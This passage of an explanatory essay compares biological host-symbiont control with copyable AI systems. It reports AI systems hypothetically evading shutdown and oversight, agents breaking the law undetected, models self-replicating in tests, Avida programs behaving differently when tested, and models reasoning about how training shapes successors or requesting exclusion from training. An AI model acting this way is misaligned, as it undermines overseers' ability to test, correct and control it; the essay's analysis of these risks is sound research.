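| Program uses STEAL | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains more by using STEAL whatever its partner does, but two programs gain less when both use it than when neither does. In standard models, such behaviour spreads when partners meet at random and cannot remember each other. Yet in runs of six million rounds, use of STEAL fell to low levels.

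One reason is that programs can run out of energy before they finish copying. According to Jha and colleagues' formula, this happens if a program takes more than about 17 units for each instruction it copies. But another of their experiments fits this explanation poorly. They made STEAL easier to evolve and varied both the amount taken and the share lost. About 20 percent of programs used STEAL whether they kept a quarter of the energy or almost all of it. Taking larger amounts should have exhausted the energy sooner, but 30 percent of programs used STEAL when it took 64 units, compared with 8 percent when it took 24.

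Jha and colleagues therefore think that the timing of copying also matters. In a simpler model, each program's energy determined its chance of copying itself over its partner. Programs that took energy from their partners won if the system compared energy levels after the encounter, because the energy they had just taken counted, but lost if it compared them beforehand. When the timing could evolve, programs that did not take energy won unless two programs taking from each other increased their total energy. Even then, those that did not take energy remained common.

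The result also depended on how the energy was distributed. When some places received much more than others, populations whose programs paired at random collapsed into simple programs with little energy. Under the same conditions, populations whose programs met only their neighbours kept more energy and more complex code. Staying near relatives likewise favoured the gentler phage in the lambda experiment.

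Energy theft spread under other rules. In one version, programs with plenty of energy received no more from the environment, and the program with more energy always ran first. A large part of the population then used STEAL, and its code became simpler.

Jha and colleagues call programs "cooperative" if they don't use STEAL, but the word means less here than in biology. These programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners, so every new copy destroys all or part of another program. The experiment shows that selection can limit one harmful way of exploiting a partner, but not that the programs became harmless to one another.

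### Worlds built for evolution

Ray designed Tierra to make evolution easy. He wrote that almost any mutation breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so he gave Tierra only 32 instructions and let programs find code by matching patterns instead of by exact address. He also kept the programs inside a simulated computer, partly because evolving code on real machines might be hard to eradicate. Tierra shows how readily parasites can appear once programs can mutate and still work, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary software can do so.

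The parasites also depended on permissions that Ray chose. The 45-instruction parasite could copy itself only because programs were allowed to run one another's code. Jha and colleagues likewise let programs read and overwrite their partners freely, but note that many real systems restrict such access.

None of these worlds has a close counterpart to *Buchnera* or mitochondria, which hosts pass to their offspring. Tierra's parasites were separate programs that used whichever host was nearby, and Avida's had to infect each new host. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how exploitation arises between neighbours than about how a host keeps an inherited partner useful for a long time.

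## Are AI systems replicators under selection?

Tierra's programs had to copy themselves, whereas people, or software they run, make almost all the copies of today's AI models. The models can still be replicators, just as transposons are even though they rely on cells to copy them. To evolve by natural selection, the models must meet Lewontin's three conditions: they have to differ, the differences have to affect how many copies get made, and the copies have to inherit those differences.

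### What copying passes on

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it responds to what people type. Each running copy is an instance, and a company can run many instances of the same weights at once. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy and change them. Such models are called open-weight models.

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools such as web browsers. An agent's behaviour depends on its weights and on several other parts that people can copy separately:

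| Part | How new versions arise | Who usually decides which versions to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or merging two models | Developers, and anyone who downloads open weights |
| Prompt (standing instructions) | People or AI models rewrite it | Developers and users |
| Memory files (notes from earlier work) | The agent adds to them as it works | Users, or the agent's own software |
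| Agent code (connects the model to its tools) | People and AI models edit it | Developers, sometimes using automatic tests |

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most differences between models come from deliberate changes rather than copying errors. For example, according to TMTPost's *实测GLM-5.3*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from later training. Developers can also merge models. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes a merged model that improved at Japanese and kept its strong English. AI systems might one day find and take up useful code from elsewhere, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages.

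Inheritance requires only that each generation resemble the one before it, not that it be an exact copy. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even a model trained from scratch reuses designs, data and training methods that worked for earlier models.

Models also differ in how often people copy them. Developers test several versions and release a few, and users adopt only some of those. AI systems increasingly help make new versions. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company adds to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that agents could eventually build and train models themselves. But people still decide which models to release.

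AI models therefore meet all three conditions. So do dogs, wheat and web browsers, and the conditions don't say which traits will spread.

### Would selection favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition between companies and between armies will push them to let AI agents make more decisions with less oversight. He expects that the agents that spread furthest will then tend to be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that multiply its own information, often at others' expense, even if it doesn't intend to.

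One of his examples compares an agent ordered never to break the law with an agent ordered not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn its owner more, and other companies will copy it. In another example, one AI system is easy to switch off, while its rival is so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be costly. The entangled system is more likely to survive, whether or not it does the work better. This could happen quickly, because AI generations can be far shorter than human ones.

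Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Today's models learn from data, and even their developers don't fully understand how they work. This shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance, but not that the models became more selfish.

His definition of selfishness is also very broad. He says an AI system that takes over someone's job often behaves selfishly, even though it may do exactly what its owner wants. It is easy to show that selection favours selfishness in this sense, since any product that people copy a lot would qualify. It is much harder to show that selection favours deceiving people or seizing power. Of his arguments, the one about the two sets of orders bears most directly on that claim.

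### Domestication and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They compare AI to domesticated animals, whose breeding people control. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not breeding from them. This is selection by Lewontin's definition, yet it favours the opposite of selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI is under selection in this minimal sense, then predicts selfish traits that are to be expected only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

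Domestication comes in degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. An animal that escapes human control and breeds freely has gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich say that an AI system would also go feral if it began copying itself without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems competing in this way would be a grave danger.

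In their account, "domesticated" AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to attack, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently. They would be fully domesticated as long as people decided which ones to copy. AI systems that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily undergo blind selection, since an intelligent system might plan its own successors.

They also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when AI developers borrow ideas from one another, because the lines of descent become tangled. This doesn't hold generally in biology. The P-element crossed from one fly species to another and spread through the new one, and bacteria pass plasmids between lineages. Borrowing makes it harder to treat a whole AI model as the thing that evolves, but a prompt or a piece of agent code that moves between models could still be a replicator.

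### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper in *PNAS*. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two kinds of AI evolution. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that AI may be moving toward the ecosystem scenario, and they see it as a possible new major transition in evolution. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* instead focuses on how new units of selection emerge in such transitions.

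In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections to the comparison with domestication. They say the comparison assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and hobbyists, companies and criminals select for different things. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers.

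Boudry replies that selection by many separate breeders is still selective breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, and breeders with different aims should produce a variety of AI systems rather than one dangerous type. That variety isn't guaranteed, because before the maize epidemic of 1970 many separate breeders had settled on the same vulnerable mitochondria. But Boudry is right that a criminal who selects a model for its ability to attack computers is choosing a harmful trait on purpose, which isn't blind evolution.

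The two sides also disagree about systems that improve themselves by testing new versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write new versions of them, and scores those versions on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues see such methods as moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine domesticated, because people chose the tasks that determine which agents have offspring.

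Their most important objection is that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as milk or wool, while developers select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which could help a system evade control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a replicator can exploit its host without being clever, as the rabies virus does.

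Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which have become far stronger than any human player but no harder to control. This supports his view that AI systems don't develop a drive to escape just by becoming more capable. It is less reassuring about whether they could escape, because a chess program only chooses moves, while a coding agent may acquire skills that would also help it copy itself.

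### Does imperfect control breed evasion?

Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect control will select for variants that get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this could make feral AI very hard to eradicate.

In a hypothetical case, a self-copying program has 100 million copies, 100 of which carry a change that makes them harder to find. The number of copies grows tenfold between clean-ups. Each clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones.

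| Clean-ups completed | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 312,500 |

The total number of copies falls for four rounds, so the clean-up seems to be working. By the fifth round, almost every remaining copy is evasive and the total is rising.

But if the program grew by only half between clean-ups, the evasive copies would also decline, by a quarter each round. Imperfect control always favours any evasive variants that exist, but it fails only if one multiplies faster than people remove it. The HUN-REN Centre reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". That is a sensible aim before any program escapes, because a large population has more chances to produce a still more evasive variant.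 After an escape, imperfect control could still succeed against a program that spreads slowly.

Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. He points out that defenders have contained computer viruses for decades and that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Neither comparison is very strong. Most computer viruses don't vary as they copy, as he and Friederich note in their paper, so they are a poor guide to a program that evolves. And a species can survive a parasite that does it enormous harm, as Australia's rabbits survived the myxoma virus.

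### The exchange of July 2026

In a condensed version of his criticism published in *PNAS*, Boudry called the paper's estimate of how close we are to dangerous AI evolution "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in the same journal, in *Reply to Boudry*, that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay when the possible harm includes the collapse of human society.

They also argued that breeding of AI systems by humans can go wrong even if no system escapes. As AI systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only by how they behave, and tests of behaviour can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Deception makes this worse because it could give a system leverage over people and eventually the means to copy itself with heritable differences.

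In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution also has downsides. For example, excessive fear of nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He accepts that the case for precaution is stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible. He also concedes that AI breeders will increasingly work without understanding what happens inside their systems, but notes that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years.

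Boudry's main objection is that a language model in use doesn't benefit from deception the way a moth benefits from mimicry. Moths whose wings fool predators leave more offspring, but he argues that a model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, the model only produces text that resembles deception, because it learned from people who deceive. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception should make a model less likely to spread.

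That last argument holds only for deception that developers notice. If a model has to pass a test before release, selection also favours variants that pass without having the trait the test is meant to measure. It therefore matters less that people do the selecting if their tests miss what they care about. Some of Cicala and colleagues' simple programs evolved to behave differently when tested, even though none escaped and the researchers had set the test.

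Boudry and Müller's team both accept that AI can evolve in Lewontin's sense and that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and Boudry supports the team's proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about whether people can keep control of copying while selecting for ever more capable systems. Boudry thinks this control is secure for now and that greater capability doesn't bring a drive to escape, while Müller's team thinks the selection is weakening it.

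### Can a system become a lineage?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to regulate until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose checking any AI system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person's help.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist in later versions.
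- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
- Something favours certain variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding removal.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

The checks apply to the whole system, since an agent with fixed weights can still change its prompt, memory and tools. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for each of these parts. Developers would also have to be able to revoke any variant, and no agent could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. They want regulators to ask of any system whether it can become a lineage.

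Their list gives no limit for any of the properties, and many ordinary products already have some of them. A coding assistant that keeps notes between sessions and can open a browser has inheritance and access to the outside world, but it can't evolve on its own if people make all its copies. Of the five properties, only copying without a person's help would take the decision about what to copy away from people.

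### What AI models can copy so far

In an earlier assessment, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering the skills that self-copying requires, such as obtaining resources and staying in operation. The models succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

Müller and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI systems copied themselves. In the 2026 experiment, the systems broke into other computers to do so. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that this poses an immediate danger. A large model's weights are so large that moving them around a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and few computers can run such a model.

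Small models are easier to move and run, but less capable. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether small models could spread among cheap household devices. Models with up to 30 billion weights managed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in a simplified test, as did stronger models. If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They think a self-replicating model would spread slowly, doubling over days, but would be hard to shut down because no single company would control the machines it ran on.

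*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices on a test network in four of five trials. It also quotes Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company and considers the test rigged in favour of success. The researchers' own software launched the programs, which had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

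Kurtzer's points limit what we can infer from the test about real networks. The test also can't show that a model would spread without instructions, but it does show that a freely available model can carry out the steps in sequence when the obstacles are low. This supports Müller and colleagues' claim that developers who select for general ability also get models that are better at copying themselves. The result doesn't affect Boudry's claim about drives, but a person could instruct a model to spread, so the model wouldn't need a drive of its own to start.

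### Copying is not yet evolution

A program that copies itself does not evolve if every copy is the same. Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

Nolan reports an Anthropic result that comes closer to evolution. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a new copy rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The notes are a form of inheritance that passes on what a copy has learned, which genes generally can't do.

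But the improvement doesn't have to come from selection. If every copy learns something and passes it on, success can rise even though no line of copies outgrows any other. To detect selection, researchers would have to let lines with different notes compete and check whether the lines with better notes left more copies.

Selection could be fast once such differences existed. Suppose one line doubles every four days and another, because of a better note, doubles every three. After 60 days, one copy of the slower line would have about 33,000 descendants, and one copy of the faster line would have about a million. At that point the program would meet Lewontin's conditions without anyone choosing what to copy, and Boudry and Friederich would call it feral.

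### Models that consider their own training

Besides being copied, a model might affect what its successors inherit through its behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic system or a person scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Later versions start from the adjusted weights.

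Højmark and Newman (2026), two researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, read the reasoning that GLM-5.3 wrote out while working through standard tests. They report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally considered how its actions would affect future models. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It did this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training or future models.

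They call this update-aware reasoning. They worry that a model with unwanted goals could use it to behave well during training, keep those goals, and act on them later. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about how to earn high scores in reinforcement learning.

OpenAI describes reasoning similar to GLM-5.3's in an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes went ahead even though its reasoning had addressed that effect. It also sometimes generated requests to leave its outputs out of training.

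These findings weaken one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments, that predictions of AI deceiving its selectors are close to circular because a model would have to be selfish already to want to hide its selfishness. A model could protect any goal it has, including one its developers gave it, without valuing its own survival. Boudry may be right that a model in use has nothing to gain by deceiving people, but its behaviour during training does affect which traits last.

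The evidence is thin. GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and thinking about an update may not have changed it. To show that a model had influenced its own inheritance, researchers would have to train it with and without such reasoning and compare the results. A clear effect would resemble an animal behaving well whenever its breeder is watching, so that the breeder keeps traits they meant to remove. It would not be natural selection, which needs competing variants. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model.

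## The cases compared, and what carries over to copyable AI systems

People still decide which AI models to copy. In biology, many hosts have kept this kind of control over a replicator, and many others lost it or never had it. The table lists the main cases, along with a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils in which the tumour cells themselves spread between animals.

| Replicator and host | Usual route to new hosts | Variation inside one host | Who depends on whom | Host control | Outcome |
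|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria in animals | Mother to offspring | Low, though new mutants arise | Each on the other | Nuclear genes, bottleneck in egg cells, removal of faulty mitochondria | Useful for over a billion years; some harmful mutants persist |
| *Buchnera* in aphids | Mother to offspring | Low | Each on the other | Special cells, control of nutrients and of entry to embryos | Useful for over 100 million years, with a decaying genome |
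| *Sodalis* in weevils | Mother to offspring | Not well known | Weevil needs it for a strong shell | Peptide that stops division, digestion after use | Useful since it replaced an older partner |
| *Hodgkinia* in cicadas | Mother to offspring | A dozen or more lineages in some species | Each on the other | Special cells, more bacteria per egg | Split into pieces or replaced by fungi in some species |
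| *Wolbachia* in insects | Mother to offspring, rarely between species | Usually low | Bacterium on host; a few hosts on bacterium | Genes that block male killing in some species | Helpful in some hosts, harmful in others |
| Rhizobia in legumes | Through the soil | Often several strains | Neither strictly | Less oxygen for nodules that fail | Mostly helpful, less so in fertilised soil |
| *Chlorella* in *Paramecium* | Cell to daughter cells, or through water | Not well known | Differs between pairs | Separate compartments, digestion | Helpful in bright light, harmful in the dark |
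| P-element in fruit flies | Parent to offspring, rarely between species | Many copies, complete and broken | Transposon on fly | Small RNAs that silence it | Spread fast, then levelled off |
| *t*-haplotype in mice | Parent to offspring, with a bias in fathers | Competes with the normal chromosome | *t* on mouse | No established suppressor | Uncommon, but over a million years old |
| Tumour in Tasmanian devils | Animal to animal | Low | Tumour on devil | Weak immune rejection | Threatens the species |

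### Conditions that recur

Four conditions recur where a replicator stayed subordinate for a long time:

- It reaches new hosts mainly through the host's own offspring.
- Few competing variants share a host.
- The host holds something that the replicator needs for copying.
- The host can stop, starve or remove variants that multiply at its expense.

The broadest evidence comes from *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017), which compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria that reportedly help them. It collected experiments in which researchers had removed the bacteria and measured how much the host's fitness fell. Removing bacteria inherited from the host's parents reduced fitness by 52 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for bacteria acquired elsewhere. For inherited bacteria that supply nutrients, the loss was 61 percent.

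These figures measure dependence rather than benefit. Jeon's amoebae, which came to need the bacteria that had killed most of their ancestors, would have scored close to 100 percent. Fisher and colleagues also left out parasites and the *Wolbachia* strains that interfere with reproduction, so their comparison can't show how often inherited bacteria are harmful. There are also exceptions in both directions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* picks up its bacteria from its surroundings in every generation and cannot live without them. Aphids reliably inherit the bacterium *Regiella*, but removing it causes them no appreciable harm.

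Inheritance gives a replicator and its host shared reproductive interests, but these are rarely enough to secure cooperation, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) argue in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, a review covering every level from genomes to insect societies. Genes in the same genome can still conflict, they write, but they all benefit from protecting it. In the plant *Arabis alpina*, this protection seems to have failed against one class of transposons, and transposon-derived DNA now takes up more space than the whole genome of related species.

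Ågren and colleagues define enforcement as any action that evolves at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour in a partnership. Two critics objected to this use of the word, but Ågren and colleagues (2020) rejected the objection. The breadth of the definition matters for AI because it can cover both a weevil's peptide, which holds back all the bacteria alike, and a legume's sanctions, which favour the better partners.

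None of the four conditions is sufficient, and some partnerships stay helpful without meeting all four. Rhizobia spread through the soil and often share a root with rivals, yet most of them help their hosts because legumes cut off nodules that fail to supply nitrogen. The *t*-haplotype passes only from parent to offspring but still harms mice, because it gains by disabling sperm that lack it. *Wolbachia* in California became more helpful without any known change in the fly. *Hodgkinia* never leaves its cicadas, yet its genome has fragmented.

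Dependence is not on the list because it does not make a partner useful. Hurst suggests that inherited symbionts may be an "evolutionary rabbit hole" for the host, one that is easier to enter than to leave. Aphids may be unable to live in hotter places because the *Buchnera* they need can't tolerate the heat.

### Who is the host of an AI model?

Nobody has tested these conditions on AI systems, so we can only apply them by analogy. The answer also depends on which larger unit we treat as the host.

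| Possible host | What links the model's copying to it | Where the link is weak |
|---|---|---|
| User | Users pay for the model or download it | One user's welfare has little effect on the number of copies |
| Company | It chooses which versions to run, and how many | Companies don't normally leave offspring |
| Society | It makes the laws and supplies chips and electricity | There is no population of rival societies for selection to act on |

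A company that runs its own model is the closest match, because it controls the copying. But a model that serves the company doesn't necessarily serve its users. Similarly, the interests of *Wolbachia* only partly match its host's, since it benefits from her daughters but not her sons.

Selection among companies is also a poor substitute for selection among hosts. In Lynch and colleagues' model, a symbiont serves its host only if there are enough hosts, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. Companies compete and some fail, but the survivors don't reproduce as hosts do.

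In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that AI could change this. If AI software contained a business's routines, knowledge and training methods, people could copy the software elsewhere, and it would recruit new staff there. The new business would resemble its parent, and market competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that left the most descendants. Rainey expects such businesses to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Selection among hosts would then be stronger, but it would favour businesses that are good at being copied, whether or not they are good for people.

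### Central and downloadable weights

If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, the model runs only where the company allows. If the company fails and nobody takes over the weights, the copying stops. In that respect the model resembles an inherited symbiont, which loses copies when its host fails to breed. The resemblance ends there, because the company has no offspring to pass the model to. Rainey describes such systems as having "persistence without descent". Retraining carries improvements forward, but the system does not reproduce.

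Downloadable weights spread more like rhizobia in soil. Anyone can copy them, many modified versions circulate, and the developer cannot recall them. A model could ruin its developer, or many of its users, and still run on thousands of other computers.

Downloadable models aren't necessarily harmful, because horizontal transmission can also favor traits that help the host. People who compare models before downloading favor qualities they can see, such as speed and accuracy. They can't select against faults that appear only later, and they have less reason to avoid faults that harm someone else.

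A model's route of transmission can also change suddenly, because one theft could turn a centrally held model into a freely circulating one. *Buchnera* can't multiply outside its host's specialized cells, but stolen weights can run on any sufficiently powerful computer.

### Withholding what copying requires

Mitochondria can't leave the cell because its nucleus holds most of the genes they need. People could try to keep AI models dependent in the same way, by keeping control of the chips, electricity and access codes that copying requires.

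Withholding computers from a model is more like the weevil's peptide than like gene transfer. Mitochondria have lost the genes that moved to the nucleus and have little chance of getting them back. A model without a computer still has all its weights and will run as soon as a suitable machine is available. Withholding computers therefore works only while people keep doing it. Similarly, *Sodalis* escaped into the weevil's other tissues once researchers silenced the gene for the peptide.

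Other differences make this control weaker than gene transfer. A mitochondrion can't get a missing protein elsewhere, but computing power is for sale. Some AI models can already do many of the steps needed to copy themselves, and small models can run on household devices. A company can also drop its restrictions if its competitors gain by having none.

Splitting a model would come closer to gene transfer. If an essential part ran only on the developer's machines, stolen copies of the rest would be useless until someone trained a replacement for the missing part. Even this would control only where the model ran, not what it did. Cells control most of what their mitochondria need, yet mutants such as *uaDf5* still multiply and harm the worms that carry them.

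### Sanctions and tests

A legume sanctions nodules according to the nitrogen they deliver. AI developers often have to judge a model by tests before release, so a model that behaves differently in tests than in use can avoid sanctions.

In a magazine essay, Rainey (2023) describes how this happened in Avida. Charles Ofria, one of the system's early developers, wanted to prevent fast-copying programs from taking over. He moved each new mutant to a separate test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Soon, mutants evolved that paused copying in the test environment and resumed in the main one. Ofria then varied the test at random, but mutants evolved that could cope with that too.

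The formula for legume sanctions shows how much this matters. Suppose that a developer deletes every harmful variant it catches. If p is the share it catches and g is a harmful variant's copying advantage, harmful variants fail to spread when (1 + g)(1 − p) < 1. In this invented example, the test catches 90 percent of harmful variants that don't recognise it and none that do:

| Harmful variants that recognise the test | Harmful variants caught | Copying advantage above which they spread |
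|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 900% |
| 50% | 45% | 82% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 5% |

If 80 percent of harmful variants recognise the test, improving it to catch all of the others raises the threshold only from 22 to 25 percent. Making the test harder to recognise, so that only half of the harmful variants recognise it, raises the threshold from 22 to 82 percent.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by judging a model's ordinary work, as legumes do with their bacteria. This is possible when faults show up quickly, such as when a program the model wrote doesn't run. It's little use against a rare catastrophic failure, because the damage comes before the sanction.

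A sanction also has to affect what later versions inherit. Switching off one misbehaving instance leaves the weights unchanged, much as starving only the bacteroids in a pea nodule would not directly reduce the number of the strain's descendants. The developer has to retrain or withdraw the weights, or change the prompt or memory file that caused the fault.

Some hosts can't tell which of their partners are cheating, but *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* points out that plants such as yuccas and fig trees can still respond to what their partners do as a group. Punishing the whole group harms good partners along with bad ones, but this matters less for copies of the same weights, because a fault in one is probably present in all of them.

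Finally, the host must be able to manage without the partner it punishes. Peas support a mediocre strain if they have no better one, and a company that has built its work around one AI model may likewise put up with the model's faults. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists growing dependence on AI for memory, decisions and coordination among the early signs of a closer union.

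### Identical copies

Copies of the same weights are as closely related as replicators can be. In Frank's model, a symbiont gains nothing by outcompeting identical neighbours, so selection inside the host stops favouring harm. Evidence from nature gives this some support. Patel and West report that symbionts that are more closely related to one another appear to help their hosts more.

But being closely related doesn't give copies a shared interest with their host. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, note that biologists have given two reasons why inherited symbionts are helpful: inheritance links the symbionts' success to their host's, and it makes the symbionts in one host close relatives. Both apply to *Buchnera*. Instances of one AI model are identical, so they meet the second condition, but they meet the first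 only if their copying depends on someone else's welfare.

Replicators that are closely related to each other can still harm their host if they don't share its interests. The cells of the Tasmanian devil's tumour, for example, all descend from one cell and multiply together at the animal's expense.

Identical AI copies could also act together against a host, perhaps without communicating. They tend to respond alike to the same situation, so whatever leads one copy to evade a control could lead the others to do it too. Natural selection among the copies couldn't produce this behaviour, because selection needs differences between them, so it would have to come from their training, their instructions or a flaw they all share. Uniformity also helps the people trying to control the copies, because they can study one to learn how the others will behave.

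Copies with the same weights still differ once they have different prompts and memory files. If they then drew on the same supply of computing power, they could face the problem that *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* describes for plasmids inside a cell. Each competitor gains by taking more, but together they can destroy the resource they share.

### Where the comparison fails

Developers can redesign an AI model to correct a fault and release new weights, but an aphid can't repair a broken gene in *Buchnera*. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Companies can also keep exact backups, so confinement need not damage a model the way it damages bacteria through Muller's ratchet. However, a bad update can reach every copy a company runs, whereas a mutation starts in one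 cell.

Foresight is another difference. Rabbits evolved resistance to the myxoma virus only after it had killed huge numbers of them, whereas people can ban something before it does harm. AI models may be able to plan too, and a model that anticipated a control could avoid it without any selection among variants. The biological cases provide no evidence about a contest in which both sides can plan.

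Humans would evolve defences against copyable AI systems too slowly for them to be of use. Ågren and colleagues report that American fruit flies evolved silencing of the P-element in less than 40 years. That is roughly 400 fly generations, and the same number of human generations would take about 10,000 years. People will have to rely on laws, technology and habits instead.

Most of the partnerships biologists can study are also ones that survived. *Discovery of a novel symbiotic lineage associated with a hematophagous leech* lists three possible outcomes when a symbiont's genome has decayed too far: the partnership breaks down, a second symbiont makes up for what the first has lost, or a new symbiont replaces the old one. According to *Human Follicular Mites*, most intracellular bacteria whose genomes keep degrading probably go extinct because other microbes replace them. Yet *Unity Makes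 Strength* counts only two documented replacements of *Buchnera*, the bacterial symbiont of aphids. Aphids that died out with their bacteria would have left no living descendants to study.

Evolution also produced these controls through the failure of many hosts. Most of Jeon's amoebae died, and one experimental fly population died out during a transposon invasion, but other fly populations remained. If the host is society as a whole, there is only one, and no better-defended society could replace it. Countries and companies can learn from one another's failures only if those failures stay local, which is less likely when they all use the same models.

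### A lineage the host produced itself

Mitochondria and *Buchnera* descend from bacteria that came from outside their hosts, whereas people made AI. But a lineage that comes from a host can still harm it, as transmissible cancers do.

Rainey's main example is transmissible cancer. An ordinary cancer begins when a cell in the body escapes the controls on cell division, and it normally dies with its host. But in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have spread to other animals and become independent lineages, which have accumulated mutations and evolved by natural selection over many generations.

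According to Ågren and colleagues, the devils are so vulnerable because they have little variation in the immune genes that help a body recognise foreign tissue. As a result, they often fail to reject another devil's tumour cells, though they now seem to be evolving resistance.

Animals stop most cancers much earlier, because cells with damaged DNA often destroy themselves. Humans have a single copy of the gene *TP53*, which helps trigger this response, while elephants have several. Elephant cells self-destruct more readily, and elephants die of cancer less often than humans despite being much larger. A comparable control for AI would be a model that stopped working when someone copied it without permission. If people could download the model's weights, they could try to train this feature away, and any copies that lost it could spread freely.

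Cancer is an imperfect precedent, however, because it begins with cells that can already divide, whereas AI models need computers that people build and power. Rainey also treats escape as rare. Duplicated genes, tools and language have changed the lineages that produced them without becoming independent of them.

A breakaway lineage can become part of its host's life cycle. In experiments with bacteria, mutant cells that exploited a simple group sometimes founded new groups, so they worked like reproductive cells. Rainey thinks AI could similarly become part of human reproduction.

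### Could humans become the subordinate part?

Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, argue that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. This would require combinations of people and AI to vary, reproduce and pass on their characteristics as a unit. Selection could then act on the combination, as it acts on a cell together with its mitochondria.

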